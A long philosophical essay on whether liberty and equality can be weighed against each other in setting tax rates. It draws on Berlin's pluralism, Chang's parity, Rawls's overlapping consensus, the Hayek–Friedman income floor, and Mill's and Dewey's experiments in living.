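Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a Riga-born philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, thought that liberty and equality are both worth having for their own sake, that more of one often means less of the other, and that no formula determines how much of each a society should have. On this view, even ideal reasoners might not agree on a tax rate. If Berlin was right, A and B may each be defending something that matters, and neither may be able to prove that the other has struck the wrong balance.

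### Goods that conflict

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin attacked the old belief that all good things must ultimately be compatible, which implies that any conflict between values results from a mistake. He argued that ordinary experience does not support this belief, because people constantly have to choose between ends they value for their own sake. He also blamed the belief for much of the political killing of his century, since rulers who think they know how to create a perfect society may consider any sacrifice justified. That is a reason to be wary of the belief, but it does not show that it is false.

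Berlin wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1988 that Machiavelli had first shaken his faith that values could be harmonised. Machiavelli wanted a republic like ancient Rome, with bold rulers and proud citizens. He observed that Christian humility would never produce one, because ruthless men would trample on the humble. Machiavelli did not condemn the Christian virtues and offered no higher criterion for choosing between the two moralities. Berlin applied the same thought to politics, writing that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs".

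Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that Berlin called values "incommensurable" when people could not fully realise them together. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can rank them. A man who cannot make both his daughter's wedding and a haircut can still easily rank the two. The wolves and lambs are also a poor example of values that cannot be ranked, since almost anyone would restrain the wolves.

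The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that liberty and equality conflict. He argued that the liberty worth caring about is the freedom to do as you like with what is fairly yours, so a fair tax takes away none of it, just as a law against murder takes away no valuable liberty. Berlin thought that people who reconcile values in this way have changed the meaning of the words. In a passage quoted on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he says he would willingly give up some or all of his freedom to prevent widespread misery, but that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". Dworkin's argument is convincing about murder but less so about taxes. If a shopkeeper pays a fair tax and can no longer afford the college his son hoped for, he has lost something, even if he has no right to complain. But his property restricts freedom too, because the police will remove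 a hungry man who takes bread from the shop, so part of the conflict between liberty and equality is about whose liberty to protect.

### Pluralism, relativism and Weber's gods

Berlin insisted that he was not a relativist. He summed up relativism as "I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne", after which there is nothing more to say. A pluralist thinks that a modern reader with enough imagination can see how someone in Homeric Greece or medieval Japan could live a full human life by ends the reader does not share. The reader can recognise these as real ends and still criticise or condemn them.

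There are many such ends, but Berlin thought they all fall within a "human horizon". He imagined meeting people who worship trees because the trees are made of wood, and who can give no other reason, such as that the trees are sacred to a goddess or stand for fertility. Berlin said he would not know what these people meant, and could not even call their values subjective.

However, a value can be easy to understand without being good, as Caligula's love of cruelty shows. Berlin therefore needed a second limit, and he named some practices on which there can be no compromise, including slavery, ritual murder and torture for pleasure or profit. He said that societies could scarcely survive without some minimum of such prohibitions. This is doubtful for slavery, because slave-owning societies lasted for centuries. He also can't easily appeal to the values that most people have held throughout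 history, since many of those people accepted slavery. His pluralism doesn't explain why he was right to condemn it.

Weber spoke of serving one value as a god and treating its rival as the devil. Berlin thought that a value we give up remains a good and that its loss should be regretted. He also thought that some decisions between values are better than others, because "in concrete situations not every claim is of equal force". The two men differ less when the claims are close in force. Berlin admitted that he had no clear reply when asked how much to sacrifice to what.

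### Two countries and a small improvement

Later philosophers developed a more exact argument that people cannot always rank goods, which Chang named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to the 1950s and gives the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument applies equally well to societies.

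Two imaginary countries, Freeport and Fairhaven, have the same size and average income. In Freeport the top tax rate is 30 per cent. People keep most of what they earn and can choose among many kinds of school, but a poor family may wait a year for an operation. In Fairhaven the top rate is 50 per cent. Everyone gets the operation within a month, but a shopkeeper needs much longer to save for a house, and nearly all children go to the same kind of school. A judge who knows both countries well, and cares about both liberty and equality, concludes that neither is the better society.

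Now suppose that Freeport finds a way to deliver its letters a day sooner at no cost to anyone. Call the improved country Freeport-plus.

1. Freeport is neither better nor worse than Fairhaven.
2. Freeport-plus is better than Freeport.
3. Freeport-plus is not better than Fairhaven, because quicker post has so little to do with what made the comparison hard.
4. If Freeport and Fairhaven had been exactly equal, any improvement to Freeport would have made it the better of the two. So they were not equal.

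If the only ways for two things to compare are "better", "worse" and "equally good", it follows that Freeport and Fairhaven are incomparable.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers the sceptic who says that one of the countries is better and the judge can't tell which. Chang compares a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea. You may find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, since you are the authority on how things taste to you. Nobody has that authority over which of two societies is more just, so for harder questions like this Chang imagines a committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, consulted opinion around the world and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence that neither is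 better, not just a lack of evidence either way.

This is less reassuring about real countries than about philosophers, because no committee could know as much about a country. A might say, perhaps rightly, that the judge has underestimated what high taxes will do to Fairhaven over thirty years. Ignorance probably explains some of people's hesitation over such comparisons. It is less likely to explain all of it, since someone can stipulate every figure in the example and still hesitate.

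Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Suppose that raising everyone's income in Freeport a dollar at a time would eventually make it better than Fairhaven, and that lowering it would eventually make it worse. Suppose also that one dollar is too little to take Freeport from worse to better. Then at some income Freeport must be neither better nor worse than Fairhaven. The two cannot be equal at that income, because then fifty cents less would make Freeport worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

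This resembles an ancient puzzle. If losing one hair never makes a man bald, it seems that he can lose them all and not be bald. The British philosopher John Broome, among others, thinks hard comparisons are vague in the same way as baldness. On this view it is neither true nor false that Freeport is better, whereas believers in incomparability say it is false. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found many counterexamples to the principle behind Broome's main argument, but also that some philosophers prefer his view because everyone already accepts that words are vague. On either view, neither A nor B can truthfully say that his preferred country is better.

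### Comparing without a common unit

MacIntyre called claims based on what people have earned and claims based on what they need incommensurable because they have no common measure. Chang warns against concluding that incommensurable things cannot be compared. The Pythagoreans, who first discovered incommensurability, found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, even though the diagonal is longer.

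According to Chang, every comparison needs a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is supposed to be better than another. Mozart cannot simply be better than Michelangelo, but he might be more creative. When A says that Freeport is better at respecting what people have earned and B says that Fairhaven is better at looking after the sick, they do not contradict each other. To disagree, they need a consideration that covers both of these merits, such as how good each country is as a society.

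A covering consideration may be just a list. "Goodness as a career", for example, can cover salary, interesting work and time for one's family. Even a list makes some comparisons easy, especially between an outstanding example of one good and a poor example of another. A country that lets children starve in order to cut its top tax rate from 2 per cent to 1 is a worse society than one that feeds them, and we can see this without units for measuring liberty and equality. So liberty and equality can sometimes be compared. But a list leaves open how much each item counts, and A, like Nozick, may object to putting his property rights on a list in the first place.

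Chang's second reply is that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". She argues for it by imagining a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a slight difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. In the same way, one could imagine Fairhaven's hospitals getting slightly worse in steps until everyone agreed that Freeport was better, and then reason back to Fairhaven as it is.

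Critics doubt this argument, and it does rely on a chain of tiny steps much like the one about hairs. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either to the other. A could then prefer Freeport and B prefer Fairhaven without either being irrational. For Chang, the great advantage of parity over incomparability is that reason still applies to such choices. But even if the argument for parity succeeds, it does not tell a government which country to imitate.

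### What reason can still rule out

Pluralists can reject an arrangement that is worse than an available alternative in every respect. If Freeport could shorten the wait for operations without raising taxes or giving up anything else, both A and B would have reason to want the change.

Pluralists can also reject a system that denies a real good altogether, such as one that holds that a child's hunger is no reason to do anything, or that working for something gives a person no claim to it. Few people hold such a view, and Nozick did not, because he could regard hunger as a reason for charity. To reject his position, pluralists have to go further and say that need can sometimes override a valid title. Berlin's view also conflicts with Rawls's fixed order of principles, since Berlin said that priorities are "never final and absolute". To accept pluralism, A and B would therefore each have to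 give up a general rule about what comes first.

People can judge particular cases without a general ranking of goods. Berlin thought that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. A small tax on large incomes to buy insulin for people who would otherwise die is easy to defend, but seizing one family's house to even out the incomes of two comfortable families is not. No rule produces these judgments, but people can give reasons for them and revise them when the facts change. If the tax bought the patients newer cars instead of insulin, most people who supported it would change their minds and could say why. A sceptic who calls such judgments arbitrary has a stronger case when two thoughtful people know all the details and still disagree, because Berlin offers no way to tell which of them has judged badly.

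### Does pluralism support liberal institutions?

Berlin wrote that pluralism entails a measure of "negative" liberty, meaning freedom from interference. If people must choose between ultimate ends, he argued, the freedom to choose has great value. But choice can be unavoidable without being valuable. The political theorist George Crowder described a further problem in an interview with Elisabetta Ambrosi (2007), *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*. Liberals rank individual liberty and toleration above other values as a general rule, while pluralism seems to rule out any such ranking.

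The English philosopher John Gray concluded that liberalism is only one way of life among many. People in a traditional society, who inherit their work and religion, may enjoy a sense of belonging that wide personal choice would destroy. Gray thought that such societies and liberal ones need a *modus vivendi*, terms on which they can coexist in peace. He did not consider a regime legitimate if it failed to meet certain minimum standards of decency.

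William Galston, an American political theorist, argued in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that pluralism supports liberalism. He reasoned that if no single way of life is best for everyone, a state has no good reason to force one on people. It should presume in favour of letting individuals and groups live by their own values, provided that members can leave. Crowder had argued in 1994 that pluralism does not support liberalism, but he changed his mind. In *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he held that people who face conflicts no rule can settle need to think critically for themselves, and that a liberal society should help them learn to. Galston would give a religious community more freedom than Crowder would to limit its children's schooling.

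Galston has a good answer to a ruler who claims to know the only good life, but a weaker one to a ruler who admits there are many and wants to preserve one that would otherwise die out. To answer the second ruler, a liberal has to add that individuals, not governments, should decide which goods to live by. Many people believe this, but it does not follow from pluralism. Berlin later told the interviewer Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but that they were not logically connected.

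### The range of acceptable tax rates

A and B both accept elections, free speech and private homes, so they can leave most of that dispute aside. Pluralism explains why each feels justified, since each is thinking of something that matters. A thinks of the hours he spent in his shop, and B thinks of a family that cannot pay for an operation. Berlin noted that values can also clash within one person, and A knows from his own parents that need matters too.

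But A may refuse the explanation. He thinks the tax wrongs him, and the pluralist tells him that his title is one claim among several. On the regress argument, pluralism is a third value system, and A can ask what entitles the pluralist to judge the other two. The pluralist can only point to A's own reactions, such as his unwillingness to let a neighbour's child starve. If A insists that this is charity and has nothing to do with justice, the pluralist cannot prove him wrong.

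Suppose that A does accept pluralism. He and B could agree that a top tax rate of 5 per cent is too low if it forces hospitals to close, and that 95 per cent is too high if it forces shops to close. They might still have no reason to prefer 30 per cent to 50, or 50 to 30. In a short message for a Toronto degree ceremony in 1994, Berlin (2014) recommended trading "so much liberty for so much equality", without saying how much of each. He had earlier written that such decisions are not purely subjective, because the form of life of one's own society dictates them. But A and B live in the same society and disagree about what it should be like, so this gives them little help.

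The limits of the range are also uncertain, and people may think two options are tied only because they have not done the research. If a study showed that rates above 40 per cent did not shorten the wait for operations, B would lose his best reason for going higher. Within whatever range remained, A and B could vote or choose the midpoint, and both would have a reason to accept the result because the procedure was fair. If the vote favoured 50 per cent, A would still have lost something worth having, and B would have reason to look for ways to reduce that loss.

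## The case for starting from what the rivals already agree on

Before A and B vote on a tax rate, they could look for what they already agree on. Both think that a thief has no right to what he stole, that nobody may own another person, and that letting a neighbour's child starve would be terrible. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that political justification has to start from points like these. We offer such justification to people who disagree with us, and they have no reason to accept a conclusion drawn from premises they reject.

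A and B can use a shared premise to argue about the disputed question, hoping that one of them will change his mind. For example, they could argue from their shared view of theft to a conclusion about land that somebody's ancestors seized. They can also act together on what they agree about and leave the rest of the dispute alone. For example, they could both vote for a children's hospital, A out of pity and B as a matter of justice, and go on disagreeing about what justice is.

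### Arguing from shared judgments

Rawls called his method "reflective equilibrium." A person starts from his considered judgments, the moral judgments he makes when he is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He looks for principles that would explain them, and where a principle conflicts with a judgment, he revises one or the other until they fit together. In the "narrow" version, he only makes his initial opinions consistent. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, he also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant work in economics and psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

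Suppose A starts from the principle that people may do as they like with what they acquired fairly. B asks him about a drought in which every well but one dries up, and the owner of the last well demands his neighbours' farms in exchange for water. Nozick considered a similar case and denied that the owner may charge whatever he likes. If A agrees, he has to limit his principle, and B can ask why the same limit does not cover a man who will die without insulin he cannot afford. A may answer that the well's owner controls the only supply of water, while no single shopkeeper controls the supply of insulin. A can also test B's principle that inequalities must benefit the worse off. Suppose two sisters inherit equal sums, one saves hers and the other spends it on travel, and ten years later the saver is much richer. If B does not think this inequality has to benefit the poorer sister, he must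 make room in his principle for people's choices, or confine it to institutions as Rawls did.

A considered judgment requires having nothing at stake, which is awkward for both men. A's opinion of his own tax bill would not count, and B's opinion of the welfare budget would not count either if he is a social worker whose salary comes from it. They would do better to discuss the taxes of a country where neither of them lives.

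Even then they might disagree. A could make an exception to his principle for wells and B could make one to his for the thrifty sister, with each keeping the rest. Critics conclude that reflective equilibrium justifies a view only relative to the person who holds it. T. M. Scanlon replies that we need not regard someone's principles as justified just because he reached them carefully. We can look for where his reasoning diverged from ours. Perhaps we began with different judgments, considered different principles, or gave up different beliefs when two conflicted. At each point we can ask who chose better. If we can't fault either line of reasoning, Scanlon thinks we should conclude that the two views are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism and not relativism.

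Scanlon's procedure is useful because it could turn a clash between two systems into a disagreement about, say, whether insulin is like water. It may also expose differences that have no good reason behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced even professional philosophers, and that expertise did not protect them. A and B could guard against the effect of order by going through the same cases in both orders. But the method cannot correct someone who has monstrous starting judgments and never doubts them, and if A and B turn out to be equally justified, they still won't have settled on a tax rate.

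### Agreeing for different reasons

Rawls thought that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society loyal to one religion or one complete moral philosophy. He therefore looked for principles that apply only to a society's basic institutions and that people could accept from within different doctrines. In his model of such an overlapping consensus, a religious believer supports a free constitution because her faith teaches that belief must be voluntary. A follower of Kant or Mill supports it because he values autonomy or individuality. A third citizen has no complete philosophy but thinks that the political values of fairness and mutual respect normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

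In an overlapping consensus, unlike a truce, each party supports the arrangement on moral grounds and would keep doing so after becoming strong enough to break it. Rawls's example of a truce is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it had the power.

Rawls conjectured that a truce can become a consensus. Few people have worked out how their religion or philosophy bears on politics, so they can come to value toleration for the peace it brings before asking whether their doctrine permits it. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine. He suggested that people find it hard to believe that those they have long cooperated with on fair terms are damned. The history of toleration fits this conjecture well. Economic disputes may be harder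 to settle this way, because redistribution takes money from some people to benefit others, whereas a Catholic loses nothing by letting a Protestant pray.

Rawls's consensus is modest in content. It includes the basic liberties, their priority over other political aims, and enough material means for every citizen to use those liberties. He listed the requirements of distributive justice among the questions that would remain controversial.

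The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observed that people who disagree about abstract principles can often agree on a particular policy. Rawls had hoped for agreement on the principles themselves, even among people who disagree about policies. In Sunstein's view, some people may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, some for the stability of its ecosystem, and some because it might yield a medicine, yet all can support the same law. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, because the parties accept a result and perhaps a modest reason for it without settling the theory behind it.

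One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had detailed enough evidence to identify them. The commission gave up both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, with specific reasons for each departure. Sunstein thinks an advantage of such decisions is that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest convictions false.

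Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, asked what entitles people to enforce a moral rule on those who disagree. He answers in *Précis* that everyone subject to the rule must have reasons to accept it, based on whatever they themselves care about, though they need not think it the best rule. Lister (2011) explains how this test works in a review of Gaus's book *The Order of Public Reason*. Gaus imagines "Members of the Public", slightly idealised versions of real people who reason well from those people's own values. Each compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. If anyone would rather have no rule, the proposal fails. The proposals that pass form an "eligible set", which people may rank in very different orders. A society can settle on one of them by voting or by gradually forming a habit, such as driving on the same side of the road.

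This gives A and B less to prove. A only has to show that B has reason to prefer living under a 30 per cent tax rate to having no common rules about property, not that the rate is just by B's principles. Gaus belonged to the same broad tradition as A, but in *The Range of Justice* he expected most or perhaps all acceptable systems of property to include transfer payments.

### The income floor

Friedrich Hayek rejected the idea of social justice. Econlib (2014), an economics website, quotes his complaint that it requires a society to assign "particular shares of the product" to different people or groups, which would mean continually interfering with the market. Yet he accepted a guaranteed minimum income. *Friedrich Hayek Supported a Guaranteed Minimum Income* (Kwak, 2015) quotes a passage from *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) in which Hayek takes for granted that public relief will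 keep everyone in the community fed and housed. The passage is part of an argument against compulsory state unemployment insurance, so Hayek was not endorsing the welfare state in general.

Milton Friedman went further and designed an income floor. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he reasoned that many people would help to relieve poverty if everyone else did too, but that private charity falls short in a large society because each person benefits just as much when others pay. He proposed a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level. For example, the government might pay $10,000 a year to someone who earns nothing and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar he earns.

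| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $8,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Moffitt (2003) explains that Friedman wanted recipients to take home more money whenever they worked more, which would not happen if the government cut their benefits by a dollar for each dollar they earned.

Many egalitarians want a floor as well. The sociologist Matthew Desmond argues in *Poverty, by America* that Americans should abolish poverty, both to improve and save lives and to stop living well at the expense of other people's misery. He estimates the cost at about $177 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of national income. The Niskanen Center's *Reconsidering Milton Friedman and the negative income tax* notes that Desmond never mentions Friedman's proposal, although it would be among the simplest ways to create such a floor. *Negative Income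 Tax Comes to Britain, 1955–1970* describes how Conservative and Labour governments both hoped to use a negative income tax to help the poor without the stigma of ordinary means tests.

Hayek, Friedman and Desmond could therefore agree that a government may tax some people to keep others out of destitution, and that the poor should not have to depend on finding a generous donor. Market liberals make a real concession here by giving up the claim that all redistribution wrongs the taxpayer, though the agreement leaves much unsettled.

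- They disagree about the level. Hayek wanted to prevent hunger and homelessness. B, following Rawls, would raise the floor until raising it further made the poorest worse off.
- They disagree about the conditions. Hayek would pay only in cases of "proved need". The Niskanen Center's *Hayek, republican freedom, and the minimum income* contrasts his opposition to unconditional payments with Friedman's support for them.
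- They disagree about the financing. Hayek opposed taxing large incomes at higher rates than small ones, as B would like to do. Friedman also wanted his payments to replace other welfare programmes, while many egalitarians want a floor in addition to public services.
- They disagree about the grounds. An egalitarian thinks the poor have a claim of justice to a share of their society's wealth, which Hayek denied.

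The level, the financing and the incentive to work also constrain one another. In Friedman's scheme, payments stop at an income equal to the floor divided by the rate of withdrawal, which is $10,000 ÷ 0.5 = $20,000 in the example. If A and B wanted the poor to keep 75 cents of each dollar they earned, payments would continue up to $10,000 ÷ 0.25 = $40,000. Many more people would then receive money, and taxpayers would have to fund it. A and B could therefore agree completely on the floor and still disagree about tax rates.

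The reason for a minimum income also affects how high it should be. In 1979 Hayek described it as protection against a risk common to everyone in a large society, where people can no longer count on the small group they were born into, although the Basic Income Earth Network's summary *Matt Zwolinski, “Why Did Hayek Support a Basic Income?”* (2014) says he never explained why he wanted one. Insurance of this kind might cover only food and shelter. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski reconstructs a different argument for Hayek, that people need enough wealth to be immune to coercion by others. This would require a higher minimum, since a worker has to be able to survive for some time after refusing a bad employer. If the minimum is instead a fair share of the national wealth, it should rise as the country grows richer. People can create a minimum income without choosing between these reasons, but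 they face the choice again whenever they have to revise the amount.

Whether such an agreement is more than a truce depends on why each person joins it. Tomasi, in *Free market fairness*, points out that some market-liberals may welcome benefits to the poor because such benefits prevent unrest that would disrupt production. Someone who wanted a floor only for this reason would stop supporting it once the police could keep order more cheaply. Hayek's reason passes Rawls's test better, because people would still face the risk of destitution no matter how powerful market-liberals became.

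### What the overlap leaves out

Not all market-liberals share this consensus. Nozick's theory does not allow the government to tax one person to support another, except as restitution for past wrongs. Hazlitt (1969), a market-liberal journalist, predicted a "calamitous erosion of incentives" from a guaranteed income and attacked Friedman's version as well. The American government later adopted part of Friedman's idea in the Earned Income Tax Credit, which Moffitt describes as operating on a much larger scale than Friedman had imagined. But the politicians agreed only to reward low-paid work and left out the income floor, so someone with no earnings gets nothing from the credit.

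A critic could say that this always happens, because people who look for common ground find it where they were not really disagreeing and leave the disputed question unresolved. Rawls largely accepted this. He wrote that we should expect to resolve only a few questions of political justice, and that political wisdom lies in picking out the most urgent of them. This is a reasonable answer for a family with nothing to eat, to whom having a floor matters far more than the top tax rate, but it is less satisfying for A and B, who were arguing about whether that rate should be 40 or 50 per cent.

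The policy they share can still give them premises for arguing about the rest. Rawls thought that agreement about justice is useless unless people also agree on how to assess evidence, and he proposed that they rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. If A accepts a floor because he does not want children to go hungry, and a careful study finds that children still go hungry at $10,000, he has a reason of his own to raise it. But if hunger is all he cares about, this argument gives him no reason to raise it further once the children are fed.

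### Who counts as reasonable

Neither Rawls nor Gaus seeks agreement from everyone. Gaus asks what "good-willed" and "reasonable" people could accept, and critics suspect that philosophers use such words for people who are already liberals. In a reply to Gaus, the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack imagined a man whose ambition is to be a magnificent random killer, and who has no reason of his own to accept a rule against murder. Mack suspected that Gaus could exclude him only by limiting the test to people who already think of everyone as free and equal. Mack thought the natural justification for enforcing the rule on the killer was that his victims really are free and equal, whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that perfectly reasonable and well-informed people would not disagree, and that if Gaus meant people who are only fairly reasonable, their mistakes should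 not limit what justice can require.

Rawls conceded that a liberal cannot stay entirely neutral. If someone insists that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil war, a liberal may have to deny it, and so assert part of his own view about religion. Rawls advised him to assert no more than he needs to. The boundary therefore favours people who are willing to live with those they disagree with. That bias seems tolerable, and it does not affect A and B, who are both willing. It would become intolerable if B called A unreasonable simply for opposing the floor, because then no disagreement could count against B's consensus. To prevent this, liberals have to define reasonableness by how people treat their opponents, not by what they conclude.

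Gaus's test may also favour one side because its result depends on what people compare. If A compares a property system that includes a floor with having no property rules at all, he should accept the system, since without rules anyone could take his shop. But if he compares the floor alone with no floor, he may prefer no floor and so veto it. Lister reports that Gaus tests rules one at a time and treats the absence of a rule as needing no justification. Gaus therefore argued that a strong right to welfare would fail, because people who believe in desert would refuse to help the "undeserving", although a weaker duty of assistance might survive. B can reply that policing A's shop must also be justified to the person who owns nothing. Hemmingsen, in *Coercion, Value and Justice*, starts from much the same opposition to coercion as Gaus but concludes that the state should equalise wealth. He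 reasons that any rules about who deserves what will coerce those who lose by them, and that the losers deserve compensation. So the requirement that everyone have sufficient reason cannot decide between A and B until they agree on what counts as the absence of coercion, which is close to their original disagreement.

### When everyone agrees on something unjust

Sunstein admits that incompletely theorised agreements may be unjust. The Sentencing Commission, for instance, may have built the prejudices of past judges into its guidelines by relying on past sentences. Rawls's test for a truce does not rule out unjust agreements, because two slave owners could agree about slavery on what they took to be moral grounds, and go on agreeing however the power between them shifted. The danger is greatest for people who have no part in the agreement. Hayek promised a minimum to every "member of the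 community", but A and B might easily agree that foreign farm workers are not members, and then neither would object to excluding them.

Rivals can start from an agreement and later revise it, because in reflective equilibrium people may revise any judgment, even one everybody shares, if it conflicts with something they are surer of. Opponents of slavery often argued this way. Abraham Lincoln said in 1857 that a black woman had a natural right to eat the bread she earned with her own hands, and many of the white voters he was addressing firmly believed this about themselves. He used that conviction, which A would recognise, against a practice that most of them tolerated.

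Sunstein thinks shallow agreements even make such changes easier, because people who haven't committed to a complete theory of equality can extend it to new groups as they learn more. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, likewise proposes that societies use incompletely theorised agreements to make progress over time. But somebody has to notice the conflict and bring it up, and the people an agreement suits have little reason to look for one. A and B are more likely to learn from somebody who has tried to live on their floor that it is too low or excludes people it should cover.

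## The case for testing values by living under them

Suppose a family spends a winter on the income floor that A and B agreed on and finds that it covers food and rent but not heating. The family has learned something that neither man discovered by arguing. Some philosophers think people can test values in a similar way, by living under them and seeing what they think of the results. Such a test might help A and B even where they have no shared premise left.

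### Mill's upbringing as an experiment

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote of "experiments of living" in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He reasoned that people are fallible and that most of what they take for truth is half-truth, including their beliefs about how to live. They should therefore be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't injure others, and find out in practice what each is worth. Later philosophers use the term "experiment in living" for putting a value or principle into practice so that those who live under it can judge the results.

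Mill's childhood was something like this. His father educated him at home, under strict daily supervision, to be a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by the quantity of pleasure. Mill had a "mental crisis" at twenty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* recounts. He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised he would not. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry, and he later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

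The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's crisis was a valid test of Bentham's idea of the good. Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that Anderson thinks a conception of the good should help a person understand why his life has gone wrong and how to put it right. Bentham's theory did neither for Mill. But Mill's upbringing could also explain the crisis. He had studied intensely from early childhood under heavy expectations, and a boy brought up that way on Aristotle or the Bible might have broken down too. Mill's later ideas helped him to recover, which counts in their favour, though one young man's recovery is not much evidence about what is good for everyone.

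Mill was also defending experiments in matters that do not primarily concern other people, and a tax concerns everyone who pays it or lives on the revenue. A can't try a rate of 30 per cent by himself while B tries 50. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whom Schliesser discusses, extends Mill's idea to groups that try out new rules for living together over many years. This extension makes the idea relevant to taxes, but it also means some people will have to live under an experiment they never agreed to.

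### Value judgments as predictions

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that experience could test value judgments of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he distinguished liking something from judging that it is worth liking. For example, a woman likes ice cream but notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She has to decide whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. If she judges that the lactose-free kind is best, she is predicting that she will like the taste and will not be ill, which she can test by eating some. If she is ill again, she has reason to change her judgment, and perhaps to ask whether lactose was the problem.

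Dewey thought moral judgments work in the same way. The encyclopedia sums up their form as "try it, you'll like it", though by "liking" Dewey meant approving of something after considering its wider consequences, including those for other people. Argument can make a value judgment plausible, but only acting on it can confirm it. Even then the confirmation is provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how untried alternatives would turn out.

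Dewey thought that experience could test ends in this way as well as means, so people need not fix their ends beforehand. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides that she doesn't want to go to the lake. She could not know what reaching it was worth to her until she knew what getting there involved.

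Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before learning what we must give up to achieve it and what else it will bring about. A shopkeeper may want to abolish taxes, for example, until he learns what private guards would cost. Weber thought reason could not settle the choice that follows such a discovery, but Dewey saw it as another judgment to test. Dewey also measured how much a person values an end by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" (quoted in McDonald), rather than by what the person says about it.

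The weight people give to a value can change too. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may decide that style matters more when he needs a suit for job interviews, because a good impression could get him a much better-paid job. Dewey thought people cannot tell how much weight a quality deserves until they see it combined with others in the options they actually have. If he was right, A and B should not expect to work out in advance how much need outweighs how much earning.

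An obvious objection is that the walker turned back only because she already valued her safety. Dewey accepted that deliberation always stops somewhere, at "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that people can examine that attachment on another occasion. This is a good answer to the claim that some values are permanently exempt from testing. It helps less when two people judge the same policy, because each may be relying on a different attachment at the time.

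### What freed people did with their freedom

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the end of slavery as a large-scale example of moral learning by experiment. Societies that freed their slaves had to find another system of labour, and many people at the time called the new systems experiments. She compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States.

Drawing on Anderson's work on the British case, Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* reports that people had assumed former slaves would work only as much as they needed to survive unless someone forced them to do more. This prediction depended largely on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and cared for nothing beyond bare subsistence.

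Slaves in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, revolted in 1791. Two French commissioners, Sonthonax and Polverel, abolished slavery there in 1793. They hoped the plantations could go on exporting sugar and coffee without it. Tshisimani's *Freedom Declaration* lists the terms they set. Field workers had to work from sunrise to sunset, six days a week. Employers could no longer whip them and docked their wages instead, but anyone who refused to work the land could go to prison. Sonthonax promised the workers a third of what the plantation earned, and Polverel about a sixth.

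According to *Accidental socialism*, a study of Haiti from 1796 to 1820, later rulers kept the plantations going to pay for defence against powers that might enslave Haitians again. The state owned and managed most of the valuable land and tried to earn as much as it could from exports. But the workers kept resisting. *Seeing Like an Anarchist*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason* of a history of Haiti, describes how they fled to the mountains or burned the sugar cane. The government eventually stopped restricting their movements and began to recognise some of their claims to land. Many became small farmers, so they were evidently willing to work, though not on the state's terms.

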